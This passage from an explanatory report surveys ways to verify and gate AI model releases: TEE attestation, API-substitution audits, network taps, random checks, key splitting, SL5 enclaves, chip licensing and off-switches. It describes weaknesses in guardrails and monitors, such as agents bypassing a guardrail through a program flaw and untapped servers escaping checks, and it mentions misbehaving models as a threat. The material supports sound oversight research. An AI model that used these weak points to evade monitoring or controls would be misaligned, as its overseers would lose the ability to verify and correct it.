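The hardware may not be secure enough yet. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider the security features of current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in Intel and AMD security technologies of this kind.

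### Proof-of-Guardrail

Reviewers may approve a model only because a safeguard, or guardrail, will screen its requests and replies. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to show that the guardrail ran. The paper is concerned with developers who advertise a guardrail but skip or change it.

A public program containing the guardrail starts inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which measures the program by hashing its code. The developer then loads its private agent, and every message to or from the agent passes through the public program. For each reply, the TEE signs a report containing the program's measurement and a digest of the request and the reply. A user can check the report to confirm that this guardrail ran before this reply went out.

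Jin and colleagues built the system on Amazon's cloud and connected it to a Telegram chatbot, where users can ask for the report. In their tests, the checks caught all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 altered reports and all 100 altered replies. Running inside the TEE made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Each report took about a tenth of a second to produce. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as the small server that would otherwise have been enough.

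Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should interpret or advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. One of the guardrails they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, and 41% of what it flagged was harmless. A malicious developer could also study the public guardrail for weaknesses, and a flaw in the surrounding program could let the agent bypass the guardrail. They advise users to accept proofs only for guardrails that the research community has tested and considers best practice.

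The proof doesn't identify the model either, because the TEE measures the public program but not the agent. In the experiments, both the agent's model (GPT-5.1) and Llama Guard ran on other companies' servers, so users had to trust those companies to run the models they advertised. If Marlow published its biology filter, it could use this method to show that the filter had screened a particular reply, but Sofia would need separate evidence that Heron-7 wrote it.

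### Comparing a service's replies with a reference model

If a service offers no attestation, outsiders may be able to examine only the text of its replies. Researchers have developed tests for customers who suspect that a provider is saving money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. The same tests could reveal an unapproved model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares the service's replies with those of a local copy of the claimed model. The test prompts have to look like ordinary traffic so that the provider can't recognize them and treat them differently. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that tests based on text alone can detect some kinds of substitution but not others. The evidence is stronger if the provider also reveals log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token.

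Honest providers make these tests harder because they run the same model with different settings. They may change its temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely tokens, or add their own standing instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for this. The auditor collects a batch of replies and uses a local copy of the claimed model to calculate how surprising each one is:

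```
surprise of a token = −log(probability the claimed model gives it)
z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation
```

The auditor then finds the temperature at which the z scores for the whole batch sum to roughly zero. This removes most of the effect of a provider's settings, which shift all the replies together. If the provider is running a different model, some individual replies tend to remain surprising, so the auditor counts the replies with a z score above 3. If the scores followed a normal curve, the claimed model would exceed 3 about once in 740 replies. Real scores don't follow it exactly, so the auditor runs the claimed model with 16 to 19 combinations of settings that an honest provider might use, then decides how many high scores to allow.

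On 26 honest services, the test had false alarm rates of at most 6.9%. The table shows how often it detected a substitute that had written about 10% of 200 replies.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short replies | Longer replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release of the same size, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | The same previous release, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
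| Qwen3.8-27B | Related model of a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Smaller related model | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek model | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Related model of a different design | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek model | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test works very well when the substitute is from another model family, and worst when it is the previous release of the same model. In one case, it detected the previous release only 7% of the time, even though that model wrote a quarter of the replies. This is a problem for a release gate, because Heron-7b is a slightly retrained Heron-7 and would probably be at least as hard to detect.

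Two older tests, including the rank-based one, detected nothing in the same short-reply setting. *API-TAIL* adapted those tests for its own comparison, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

Each *API-TAIL* audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU, so Sofia could repeat it often. But at the highest measured false-alarm rate, an honest service that she tested every month would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the results were independent. She should therefore test again after an alarm before accusing anyone.

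The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights. That requirement is easy to meet for open models that many companies serve, but Marlow would have to let someone it trusts, such as Nadia, run a reference copy of Heron-7.

### Repeating a reply with the same random seed

If the provider cooperates, an auditor can use a much more sensitive test. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes one based on how a model chooses each token. The model gives every possible token a score, adds random noise to the scores, and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence. An auditor who knows the seed can reproduce the noise and predict the choice.

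Suppose Heron-7 scores "red" at 2.0 and "blue" at 1.6, and the noise adds 0.3 to "red" and 0.9 to "blue". The totals are 2.3 and 2.5, so it outputs "blue". Nadia's copy runs on different hardware, which rounds slightly differently. Its totals are 2.31 and 2.49, so it also outputs "blue". With the same noise, Heron-7b might score the words at 2.4 and 1.3 and output "red". One mismatch proves little, so Nadia measures how far each output token's total falls below the highest total in her copy, and averages this over many tokens.

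In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. The method could distinguish a model quantized to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Small changes in temperature were harder to detect in one model when the provider and the auditor used different types of GPU. The code is public, and the method requires no extra computation from the provider.

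For open models, an auditor can use the method without the provider's help by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the noise. The method could also catch honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and put Thai or Chinese characters in the model's replies to English prompts.

### Accounting for the computers

None of this evidence covers a server that Sofia doesn't know about. Attesting OpenAI's own servers in 2022, for example, would not have revealed Microsoft's trial of GPT-4 in Bing.

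Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four tasks. A verifier must establish that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared data centres ran no other large jobs, and that there are no undeclared data centres. Verification is only about as strong as the weakest of the four, because someone who wanted to break the rules would do so where the verifier was least likely to catch them.

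They propose counting AI chips because electricity use and stored weights are harder to track. Electricity has too many other uses, and weights take up very little space. Their scheme covers only large-scale activity, which they define as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, so small companies and home computers are not inspected.

However, a release gate may need more precision than that. Suppose Marlow declares 20,000 chips and Sofia can account for 98% of their working time. The other 2% is equivalent to 400 chips running continuously, enough for 30 copies of Heron-7b at 13 chips per copy. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even when few copies are running. They think only built-in chip features and network taps might be precise enough to control such small-scale use.

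### MIRI's design for checking a data centre

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a more precise system. The draft is about an agreement between rival states. It assumes that a government and all its companies may be working together to deceive the other side, and that the other side may be trying to steal their secrets.

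The system would work like this if Sofia's government were checking Marlow:

1. Marlow arranges its servers in groups whose only connection to the outside passes through a network tap, a device that copies the traffic.
2. The tap computes digests of the traffic and sends only these to Sofia and Marlow. Marlow keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it, and a list of what each digest represents.
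3. Sofia later chooses some of the digests at random.
4. Marlow feeds the matching traffic into an auditing room in its own data centre, which has no connection to the internet. Three sets of computers check it. Marlow trusts one set, Sofia trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
5. Each set confirms that the traffic matches the digests, runs the declared model on the same requests, and checks that it gives the same replies and is on the approved list.
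6. If all three agree, a short result goes to both sides.

Marlow cannot rewrite its records after learning which ones Sofia chose, because the new versions would not match the digests she already holds. If Marlow does not produce the traffic for a digest, it fails the check. If the model gives different replies, or the three sets of computers disagree, the two sides have to investigate.

Cankaya's system relies on duplicate calculations and simple optical parts, so neither side has to trust a chip made by the other. A fibre splitter, for example, is little more than two strands of fused glass, and both sides can inspect it under a microscope. He chose this approach because he considers it almost impossible for rival states to agree on a trustworthy processor, and notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades with little success.

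The auditing computers must be able to reproduce Marlow's calculations exactly, but rounding usually varies between machines. Cankaya argues that exact reproduction is possible if Marlow records the type of chip, the software versions, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment.

### The arithmetic of random checks

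Sofia doesn't have to repeat all of Marlow's work. If a fraction p of the records is false and she checks n records at random, her chance of finding at least one false record is:

```
chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

p = 1%, n = 300:   1 − 0.99^300 = 1 − 0.049 = 95.1%
```

Cankaya gives the results for other sample sizes:

| Records checked | If 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
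| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so 300 checks would be about equally effective against the same percentage of false records whether Marlow served ten thousand requests a day or ten billion. This makes the method practical for very large data centres.

As with Nadia's sample of promotions, random checks can easily miss a rare event. If Marlow used Heron-7b for just one of ten million recorded requests, 300 checks would have a 0.003% chance of finding it. Repeated checks help if the cheating continues. If Marlow used Heron-7b for 0.1% of requests, 300 checks a week would probably miss it in the first week but have a 95% chance of finding it within ten weeks. Cankaya expects states to want to keep any cheating secret, so they would have to escape detection every time.

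The formula holds only if Sofia chooses truly at random and every check of a false record exposes it. If a check exposed a false record only half the time, her chance of success with 300 checks would fall from 95% to about 78%.

Records can also fail a check when no one has cheated. If a technical fault affected one record in 10,000, a sample of 300 would include at least one faulty record about 3% of the time. With daily checks, Sofia would get a false alarm on about 11 days a year. Cankaya warns that an agreement could quickly collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating, and that deterrence would weaken if a cheater could blame everything on faults. He wants the two sides to agree in advance how to investigate, but leaves the details open.

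Most importantly, the calculation covers only committed records, whose digests Sofia already holds. A server without a tap produces no committed records, so Marlow could run Heron-7b on 10,000 untapped chips and pass every check, however many records Sofia examined.

### Six layers of verification

To find undeclared computers, Sofia has to look beyond the data centres Marlow has told her about. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks:

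| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in July 2025 | Cost or main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Some features exist, but probably not secure enough | Replacing 4 million insecure chips could cost $120 billion |
| Network taps | Devices compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | Needs research and testing | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
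| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use show whether declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Unsolved technical problems | Small error margins might require a sensor for every chip |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on whether staff can lie convincingly |
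| National intelligence | States gather their own evidence | Already in use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The technical layers would work alongside physical controls on chips. Inspectors could track random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, to check that nobody is assembling them into an undeclared data centre. Chips that companies have already bought would be difficult to track, because inspectors would have to find out where they are and who owns them.

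The three layers that rely on people are the most useful today, and they can reveal undeclared data centres as well as false records. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly. A technician who knew of a data centre missing from the declarations could then report it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini, so a project on that scale would be hard to keep secret. Loading an unapproved model onto existing servers takes far fewer people, though, and could take even fewer as AI systems take over more of the work.

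### What exists and what is still on paper

Nobody has built Cankaya's whole system. He describes some parts as ordinary engineering and others as open research problems, and he asks readers to point out mistakes in the draft.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products, including 60 devices on the German stock exchange's network | A tested version for rivals who distrust each other's processors |
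| Devices that remove hidden signals from traffic | A university prototype on a programmable switch | A version built into fixed hardware |
| Exact repetition of a model's calculations | Cankaya's demonstration on a model with 4 billion parameters | An efficient version |
| Auditing room | Simpler systems for inspecting nuclear warheads | A secure version for AI, and agreed rules for using it |
| Tests of what a server's memory contains | Early experiments | A demonstration that can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's |

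The memory tests could help Sofia check for hidden models on declared servers. She would fill a server's memory with random data and then quickly ask for pieces of it. If the server returned the right pieces in time, it would have no room left for Heron-7b. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their built-in drives would take hours. Customers could not use the servers during the test.

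As of early 2025, most of the specific research problems that Baker and colleagues list for the technical layers were getting little or no attention. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of tamper-resistant devices, and between $2 million and $10 million expected in 2025 for a wider range of hardware. Replacing insecure chips, by comparison, might cost $120 billion.

A domestic regulator would have an easier job than a rival state. Baker and colleagues note that their scenario is unusual because chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users might all be colluding. A regulator who trusts the chip manufacturer and the cloud company could ask them for delivery and rental records, and might not need three sets of auditing computers.

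### Objections

Companies will object to the cost. Cankaya's target is for the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The random checks would probably be affordable. He calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 zero-knowledge proofs a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. If no proof failed that day, an outsider could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of the work broke the rules. A model 100 times larger might need ten times as many GPUs. The cost of the physical measures is harder to estimate because they include guards, inspections, shielding and perhaps millions of sensors.

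Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because the auditing room would handle model weights and customers' data. Cankaya replies that neither would leave the data centre, even in encrypted form. Marlow would see every message sent to Sofia and could check that it contained only the agreed result. But the room would contain computers that Sofia's side had built, and Cankaya accepts that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A deliberate malfunction could convey one bit, so he proposes a limit on the number of faults. A company would be taking a large risk if it accepted such a room before independent experts had tried to break into it.

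Undeclared hardware is the biggest gap in the technical evidence. Cankaya assumes that guards and inspectors have already secured the site and that the servers can communicate only through the taps. He thinks shielding and jamming could reduce other channels to less than a few kilobits per second, though not to zero. Baker and colleagues rely on chip tracking, whistleblowers and intelligence to find undeclared sites, with satellite images as a supplement. These methods are more likely to find a large secret data centre than a few dozen chips in an office building.

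Neither system can track published weights. Once Marlow publishes Heron-7, no list of data centres will include every copy. A model with 8 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits each, takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. Baker and colleagues expect violations to become easier as chips and algorithms improve, and don't think verification can hold back a given ability indefinitely. They think it can give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before those models spread. The decision to publish a model's weights therefore needs a release gate's strictest review, because no later check can show who is running them.

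## Can an outside party hold a key without which the model cannot run?

Marlow's leaders can switch off the check that counts their reviewers' signatures. Attested servers and random inspections would reveal an unapproved model, but only once it was running. To stop the model from starting, someone outside Marlow has to control something it needs. The weights are too large and too often in use for an outsider to hold, but Marlow could encrypt Heron-7's terabyte file with a 256-bit key. A server could then load the model only if several parties, at least one of them outside the company, agreed to supply the key.

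### Splitting a key

Secret sharing divides a key among several holders so that a set number of them can recover it, while any smaller group learns nothing about the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Its simplest form uses the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not.

Suppose the key is the number 5, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A program picks a random slope, here 3, which gives the line f(x) = 5 + 3x modulo 17. "Modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17, so the numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Each holder receives one point on the line:

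```
Marlow   x = 1:   5 + 3×1 = 8
Nadia    x = 2:   5 + 3×2 = 11
Sofia    x = 3:   5 + 3×3 = 14
```

The key is the line's value at x = 0. Any two holders can work out the slope and follow the line back to it:

```
Marlow and Nadia:   slope = 11 − 8 = 3          key = 8 − 3 = 5
Marlow and Sofia:   slope = (14 − 8) / 2 = 3    key = 8 − 3 = 5
Nadia and Sofia:    slope = 14 − 11 = 3         key = 11 − 2×3 = 5
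```

Marlow's share alone reveals nothing about the key. If the key were 0, a slope of 8 would produce the share 8. If the key were 12, a slope of 13 would produce the same share, because 12 + 13 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible keys has exactly one slope that produces this share, and the program chose the slope at random, so all 17 keys remain equally likely, and a faster computer can't narrow them down. Real systems use the same arithmetic with numbers of 256 bits or more. To require three holders for recovery, the program uses a curve with a squared term instead of a line.

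In this example, Nadia and Sofia could recover the key without Marlow. To prevent that, the program can first split the key, 5, into two random numbers that add up to it modulo 17, such as 12 and 10. Marlow keeps the 12, and three outside holders share the 10 so that any two can recover it. Heron-7 then runs only if Marlow and two of the outside holders agree.

In secret sharing, whoever runs the program that splits the key knows the whole key from the start. The machine that reassembles the key can also keep a copy, so after the holders combine their shares once, they may be unable to stop the model from running again.

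### Signing without assembling the key

In threshold signing, the holders also have shares of a private key, but they never put the key together. Each holder uses their share to compute part of a signature, and anyone can combine enough parts into a valid signature.

The same line shows how this is possible. Marlow and Nadia could compute the key as 2×8 − 11 = 5. To multiply a message, the number 4, by the key without either of them seeing it, Marlow computes 2×8×4 = 64, which is 13 modulo 17, and Nadia computes −11×4 = −44, which is 7 modulo 17. The sum is 20, or 3 modulo 17, the same as 5×4. In this toy version, an observer could divide the result by 4 to find the key, so real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody can feasibly reverse.

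Threshold signing works well for approving release records because the holders can sign a hundred of them without exposing the key. But a missing signature won't stop Heron-7 from running if Marlow has an unencrypted copy and a server that doesn't check for signatures. Encryption locks the file, but the server must eventually have the key to run the model. With either method, the gate needs hardware that Marlow owns but cannot override.

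### Releasing the key only to an approved machine

The holders can require an attestation before they supply their shares. As with attested serving, Marlow's serving program starts inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and sends the holders a signed report with its measurement and a fresh encryption key. Each holder checks that the measurement is on the approved list and that the release record for Heron-7 has valid, unexpired signatures. The holders then use the key to encrypt their shares so that only this TEE can read them. The program combines the shares, decrypts the weights, confirms that their digest is 9f3a and begins to answer users.

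Restarting the machine clears its memory, so it has to request the key again. The program can also erase the key every week unless the outside holders renew their consent. This lets the holders withdraw consent after a release, which they could not do if they handed over the key permanently.

The holders must trust that the serving program never writes out the key or the weights, and that the TEE protects both even on a machine in Marlow's possession.

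### The SL5 standard

Hardware of this kind is already part of a plan to protect weights from theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a developer would need to withstand the world's most capable state hackers, assuming an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It is a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force that wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

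Under the draft, the most sensitive models stay in weight enclaves, which are networks with no outside connection, each within a single building. Training, fine-tuning and answering requests all happen inside. Hardware limits how fast data can leave. If the limit were 100 kilobytes a second, copying Heron-7's terabyte of weights would take about 116 days. Thiergart and colleagues let each company set the limit, and note that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the model's useful output.

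Inside an enclave, accelerators (the chips that run the model) execute only signed code. Before receiving sensitive data, a chip attests to its identity and firmware. The data arrives encrypted and only the chip can decrypt it, so even someone who fully controls the surrounding server can't read it. Companies must keep verifying these attestations and record the results in a tamper-evident log.

These controls resemble the ones an outside key-holder would need, but the standard is designed to stop thieves, disloyal staff and misbehaving models, on the assumption that the company itself can be trusted.

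| Control | Who is in charge under SL5 | What would have to change if outsiders distrusted the company |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of models to protect | The company | An outsider checks that the list is complete |
| Two people must authorize operations on weights | The company vets and appoints both | An outsider holds part of the key |
| Signed code on accelerators | The company approves the code; the manufacturer signs the firmware | An outsider also signs the serving program |
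| Continuous attestation | The company checks the reports | Outsiders receive them directly |
| Approval of the building | The company's chief security officer or site manager | An independent inspector approves it |

The standard lets companies enforce the two-person rule by splitting a cryptographic secret, so an outsider could in principle hold one part. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether a company's approval of its own buildings provides meaningful assurance.

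Physical security is harder to adapt. Guards and locked doors protect the chips from thieves, but the guards work for Marlow. If Marlow is the distrusted party, the chips themselves must withstand tampering by their owner. The draft calls for tamper protection but reports that commercial security designs for AI chips leave physical attacks out of scope. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, some protections also depend on a separate processor in the server.

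### The developer's own copy

An outside key can stop Marlow from running a model only if no usable copy of the weights has ever existed outside the protected system. Heron-7 doesn't meet this condition because Marlow trained it on ordinary servers, with the weights unencrypted in memory, and engineers saved copies along the way. If Marlow now encrypts one copy and gives Nadia part of the key, she controls only that copy. She can watch Marlow delete others, but she can't confirm that none remain, because copying a file leaves no mark on it.

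The key would still restrict anyone who receives only the encrypted file, so a developer can use it to restrict a partner much more easily than to restrict itself. If OpenAI had supplied GPT-4 to Microsoft this way, and Microsoft's hardware had protected the key, Microsoft could not have tried the model in Bing without permission.

The gate has to begin before training to bind Marlow. Suppose Marlow trains Heron-8 on hardware that encrypts the weights whenever they leave a chip, using a key that nobody at Marlow has ever held in full. Outsiders hold their shares of the key before the first training step. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which only approved devices can decrypt the weights and a model cannot leave the protected hardware. A company that had built an SL5 enclave would have done part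 of this work, since it would already be training its models inside the enclave.

A training run could also require cryptographic approval from governments or other outside parties. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and rates this kind of shared control "speculative". Nobody has built a prototype. Its designers would have to decide who chooses the signers, how to manage their keys and what happens if a signer doesn't respond. Frontier training would also need TEEs that work across hundreds or thousands of chips.

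Even a perfect lock on Heron-8's weights would not stop Marlow from using what it knows to train a similar model. It could do so with the same data and code and enough unprotected chips. An outside key therefore also depends on inspectors and whistleblowers finding undeclared hardware.

### Putting the condition into chips

Other proposals would build the control into the chip itself. Under *offline licensing*, a chip stops working unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a minimal version that manufacturers could install through a firmware update. Existing chips might support it within a year if they can verify their firmware, block older versions and store data securely.

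*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a stronger version that needs new chips. Thousands of small circuits spread across each chip would control essential operations. When the chip powers on, each circuit has an allowance of zero. The circuit generates a random number, the licensing authority signs a licence for that number, and the circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Every operation uses some of the allowance, and while the allowance is zero, the circuit stops its part of the chip. The design relies on permission running out because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building.

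At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of the circuits would occupy only about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100. Licensing them would be a large operation, though. One of Petrie's calculations assumes 1,000 circuits on each of a million chips and two licences per circuit per day, or two billion licences a day. Machines would have to issue the licences, under a policy that people could approve.

Neither design can distinguish one model from another. If Marlow's chips had valid licences, they could run Heron-7b as easily as Heron-7. An authority could only punish Marlow afterwards by refusing to renew the licences, which would also stop everything else Marlow runs.

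Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, could be more selective. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This guarantee processor could enforce a rule such as "run large models only if they have passed the required tests". It might block the chip unless its owner installed updated rules about every three months. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) specifies that the rules can change only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, authorize it.

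FlexHEGs could also let a developer like Marlow commit its chips to a rule that it could not cancel for a fixed period. Other companies could verify the commitment and make the same one. This would answer the complaint that developers drop their conditions when stopping becomes expensive, without giving an outsider continuing power over Marlow. If Marlow accepted a two-year rule against running untested models, its leaders could announce a looser framework after six months, but the chips would still apply the original rule for the full two years.

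Another approach is to slow the chip. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested ways to restrict the memory system of a simulated NVIDIA A100. The most effective method reduced performance by about 80% when it left the chip with an eighth of the restricted resource. Throttling could allow time to investigate a suspicious model, and would disrupt other work less than switching off the chip. But it is a poor substitute for a release gate because the model still runs.

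| Proposal | Can it distinguish between models? | Maturity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing through firmware | No | A design; perhaps a year away on suitable chips | A software update and a licensing service |
| Off-switches throughout the chip | No | A design that needs new chips | About 0.5% of the chip's area |
| FlexHEG | Yes, in principle | Several years of research for the secure version | No firm estimate; designers aim not to raise data-centre costs significantly |
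| Throttling | No | Simulated | Fewer than about 10,000 one-bit memory cells per chip |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the more advanced mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. If work began in January 2027, outsiders could start relying on them sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Congress is closer to passing a law about where chips are. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips carry a mechanism for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them, according to a June text from the House Rules Committee (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress still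 had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act would not create a lock. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the proposal, quotes a clause that bars reading the act as requiring a kill switch. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, which opposes it, points out that some versions would have the Commerce Department assess whether such mechanisms are needed.

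Location checks are more developed than locks. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the signed reply, which shows the maximum distance the chip could be from the server. Researchers have demonstrated this on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes requiring a chip to prove its location before it can work. That would lock chips outside approved places, but a chip in an approved place could still run any model.

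### The internet's root key

Shared control of a key has worked for years in the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that nobody can forge the answers. The chain of signatures starts with one root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, has kept this key since 2010 in tamper-resistant devices at two sites in the United States.

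About four times a year, ICANN's staff and volunteers from several countries meet for a scripted ceremony in which a device signs with a key that stays inside it. At least three of the seven volunteers assigned to the site normally take part before the device will sign. ICANN broadcasts the ceremony, and anyone can check the resulting signatures.

This shows that a small organization can run a system of shared control for many years. It is weaker evidence that such a system could restrain an AI company. The root key was created inside the protected device, in front of witnesses, so nobody had an earlier copy, whereas a developer has its model's weights from the start. The root key also signs small files on a regular schedule, while a model's weights have to be in use on many chips all day.

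The greatest difference is in the participants' incentives. Nearly everyone benefits when ICANN signs the next set of keys, and the volunteers don't have to judge whether it should. Marlow, however, might lose a large sum if an outsider refused to release Heron-8. The DNSSEC ceremony has never faced that kind of conflict between the organization and its key-holders.

### Lost keys and absent signers

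A company will worry that it won't be able to make an urgent repair if a key-holder is asleep. Spare holders reduce this risk. Suppose each of three outsiders can answer within an hour 95% of the time. If Marlow depends on one of them, it will wait longer than an hour one time in 20. If any two of the three are enough, and their absences are independent, it will wait that long about one time in 138.

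DNSSEC's signing ceremonies have been disrupted before. In February 2020, a faulty safe delayed one by several days. That April, the pandemic kept volunteers at home, so some sent their keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video. The staff then produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. This kept the system working, but it gave ICANN's staff keys that outsiders normally hold. An AI company could claim a similar emergency, so the key holders should agree beforehand on what counts as one.

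Marlow should need outside consent only to start or widen a release, never to switch off a model, narrow its use or return to an approved version. Repairs to the serving program are a separate case because they change its measurement. The key holders could approve an urgent repair for three days and review it properly during that time.

Losing the key permanently would be worse. Petrie warns that if someone destroyed every copy of a chip-licensing key, the chips would stop for good, and recommends encrypted backups in several places. Licences that last for days would also give the authority time to restore a broken connection. But the longer a licence lasts, the longer a chip that should no longer run can keep running.

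### Holders under pressure

An outside holder can be bribed, threatened or ordered by a court to cooperate. A holder in Marlow's own country adds little protection against that country's government, so it helps to spread the outside shares across three countries. If any two of the three shares are enough, a government that controls one holder can neither release the model nor block its release. A government that controls two can block the release, and can also release the model if Marlow cooperates.

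Pressure can also be gradual, since a holder that depends on Marlow's fees may become as reluctant to refuse as an auditor would. The safest holder only checks that the required signatures and attestations exist, and supplies a share if they do. It should not judge whether Heron-8 is safe. Its checking program could be public, and every use of a share could go into a public log. Outsiders would then see an approval that broke the rules, though perhaps too late. Petrie and colleagues observe that proving an authority has not issued a licence is harder than proving that it has.

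### Power over everyone's computers

Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralize information and power, and they want several parties to approve any enforcement action. Ansari considers the authority to disable chips remotely a source of geopolitical leverage that many states would find unacceptable. Nvidia has campaigned against the Chip Security Act with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia sells chips, so its objection is self-interested, but a mechanism that could stop a country's computers would still be an attractive target for hackers and governments.

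Petrie and colleagues agree that a worldwide regime would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest requiring several major states to approve each rule, or using the hardware only to verify what chips do. Verification alone gives states no new power to coerce anyone, but it also can't stop a release.

For a release gate, a key to one model's weights carries much less of this risk than a licence for every chip. If the key's holders abuse their position, Marlow loses the use of Heron-8, but hospitals and weather services that use the same kind of chip are unaffected. Unlike a chip licence, though, the key can't stop a developer that trained its model outside the system.

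If governments license chips, they could guarantee that some computing is always available. Petrie and colleagues compare this guarantee to a bill of rights. Small groups of chips could keep running without a licence, and so could models that the authorities had irrevocably approved. However, nobody could reliably correct a mistake in these guarantees. If an approved model later turned out to be dangerous, the chips would still run it.
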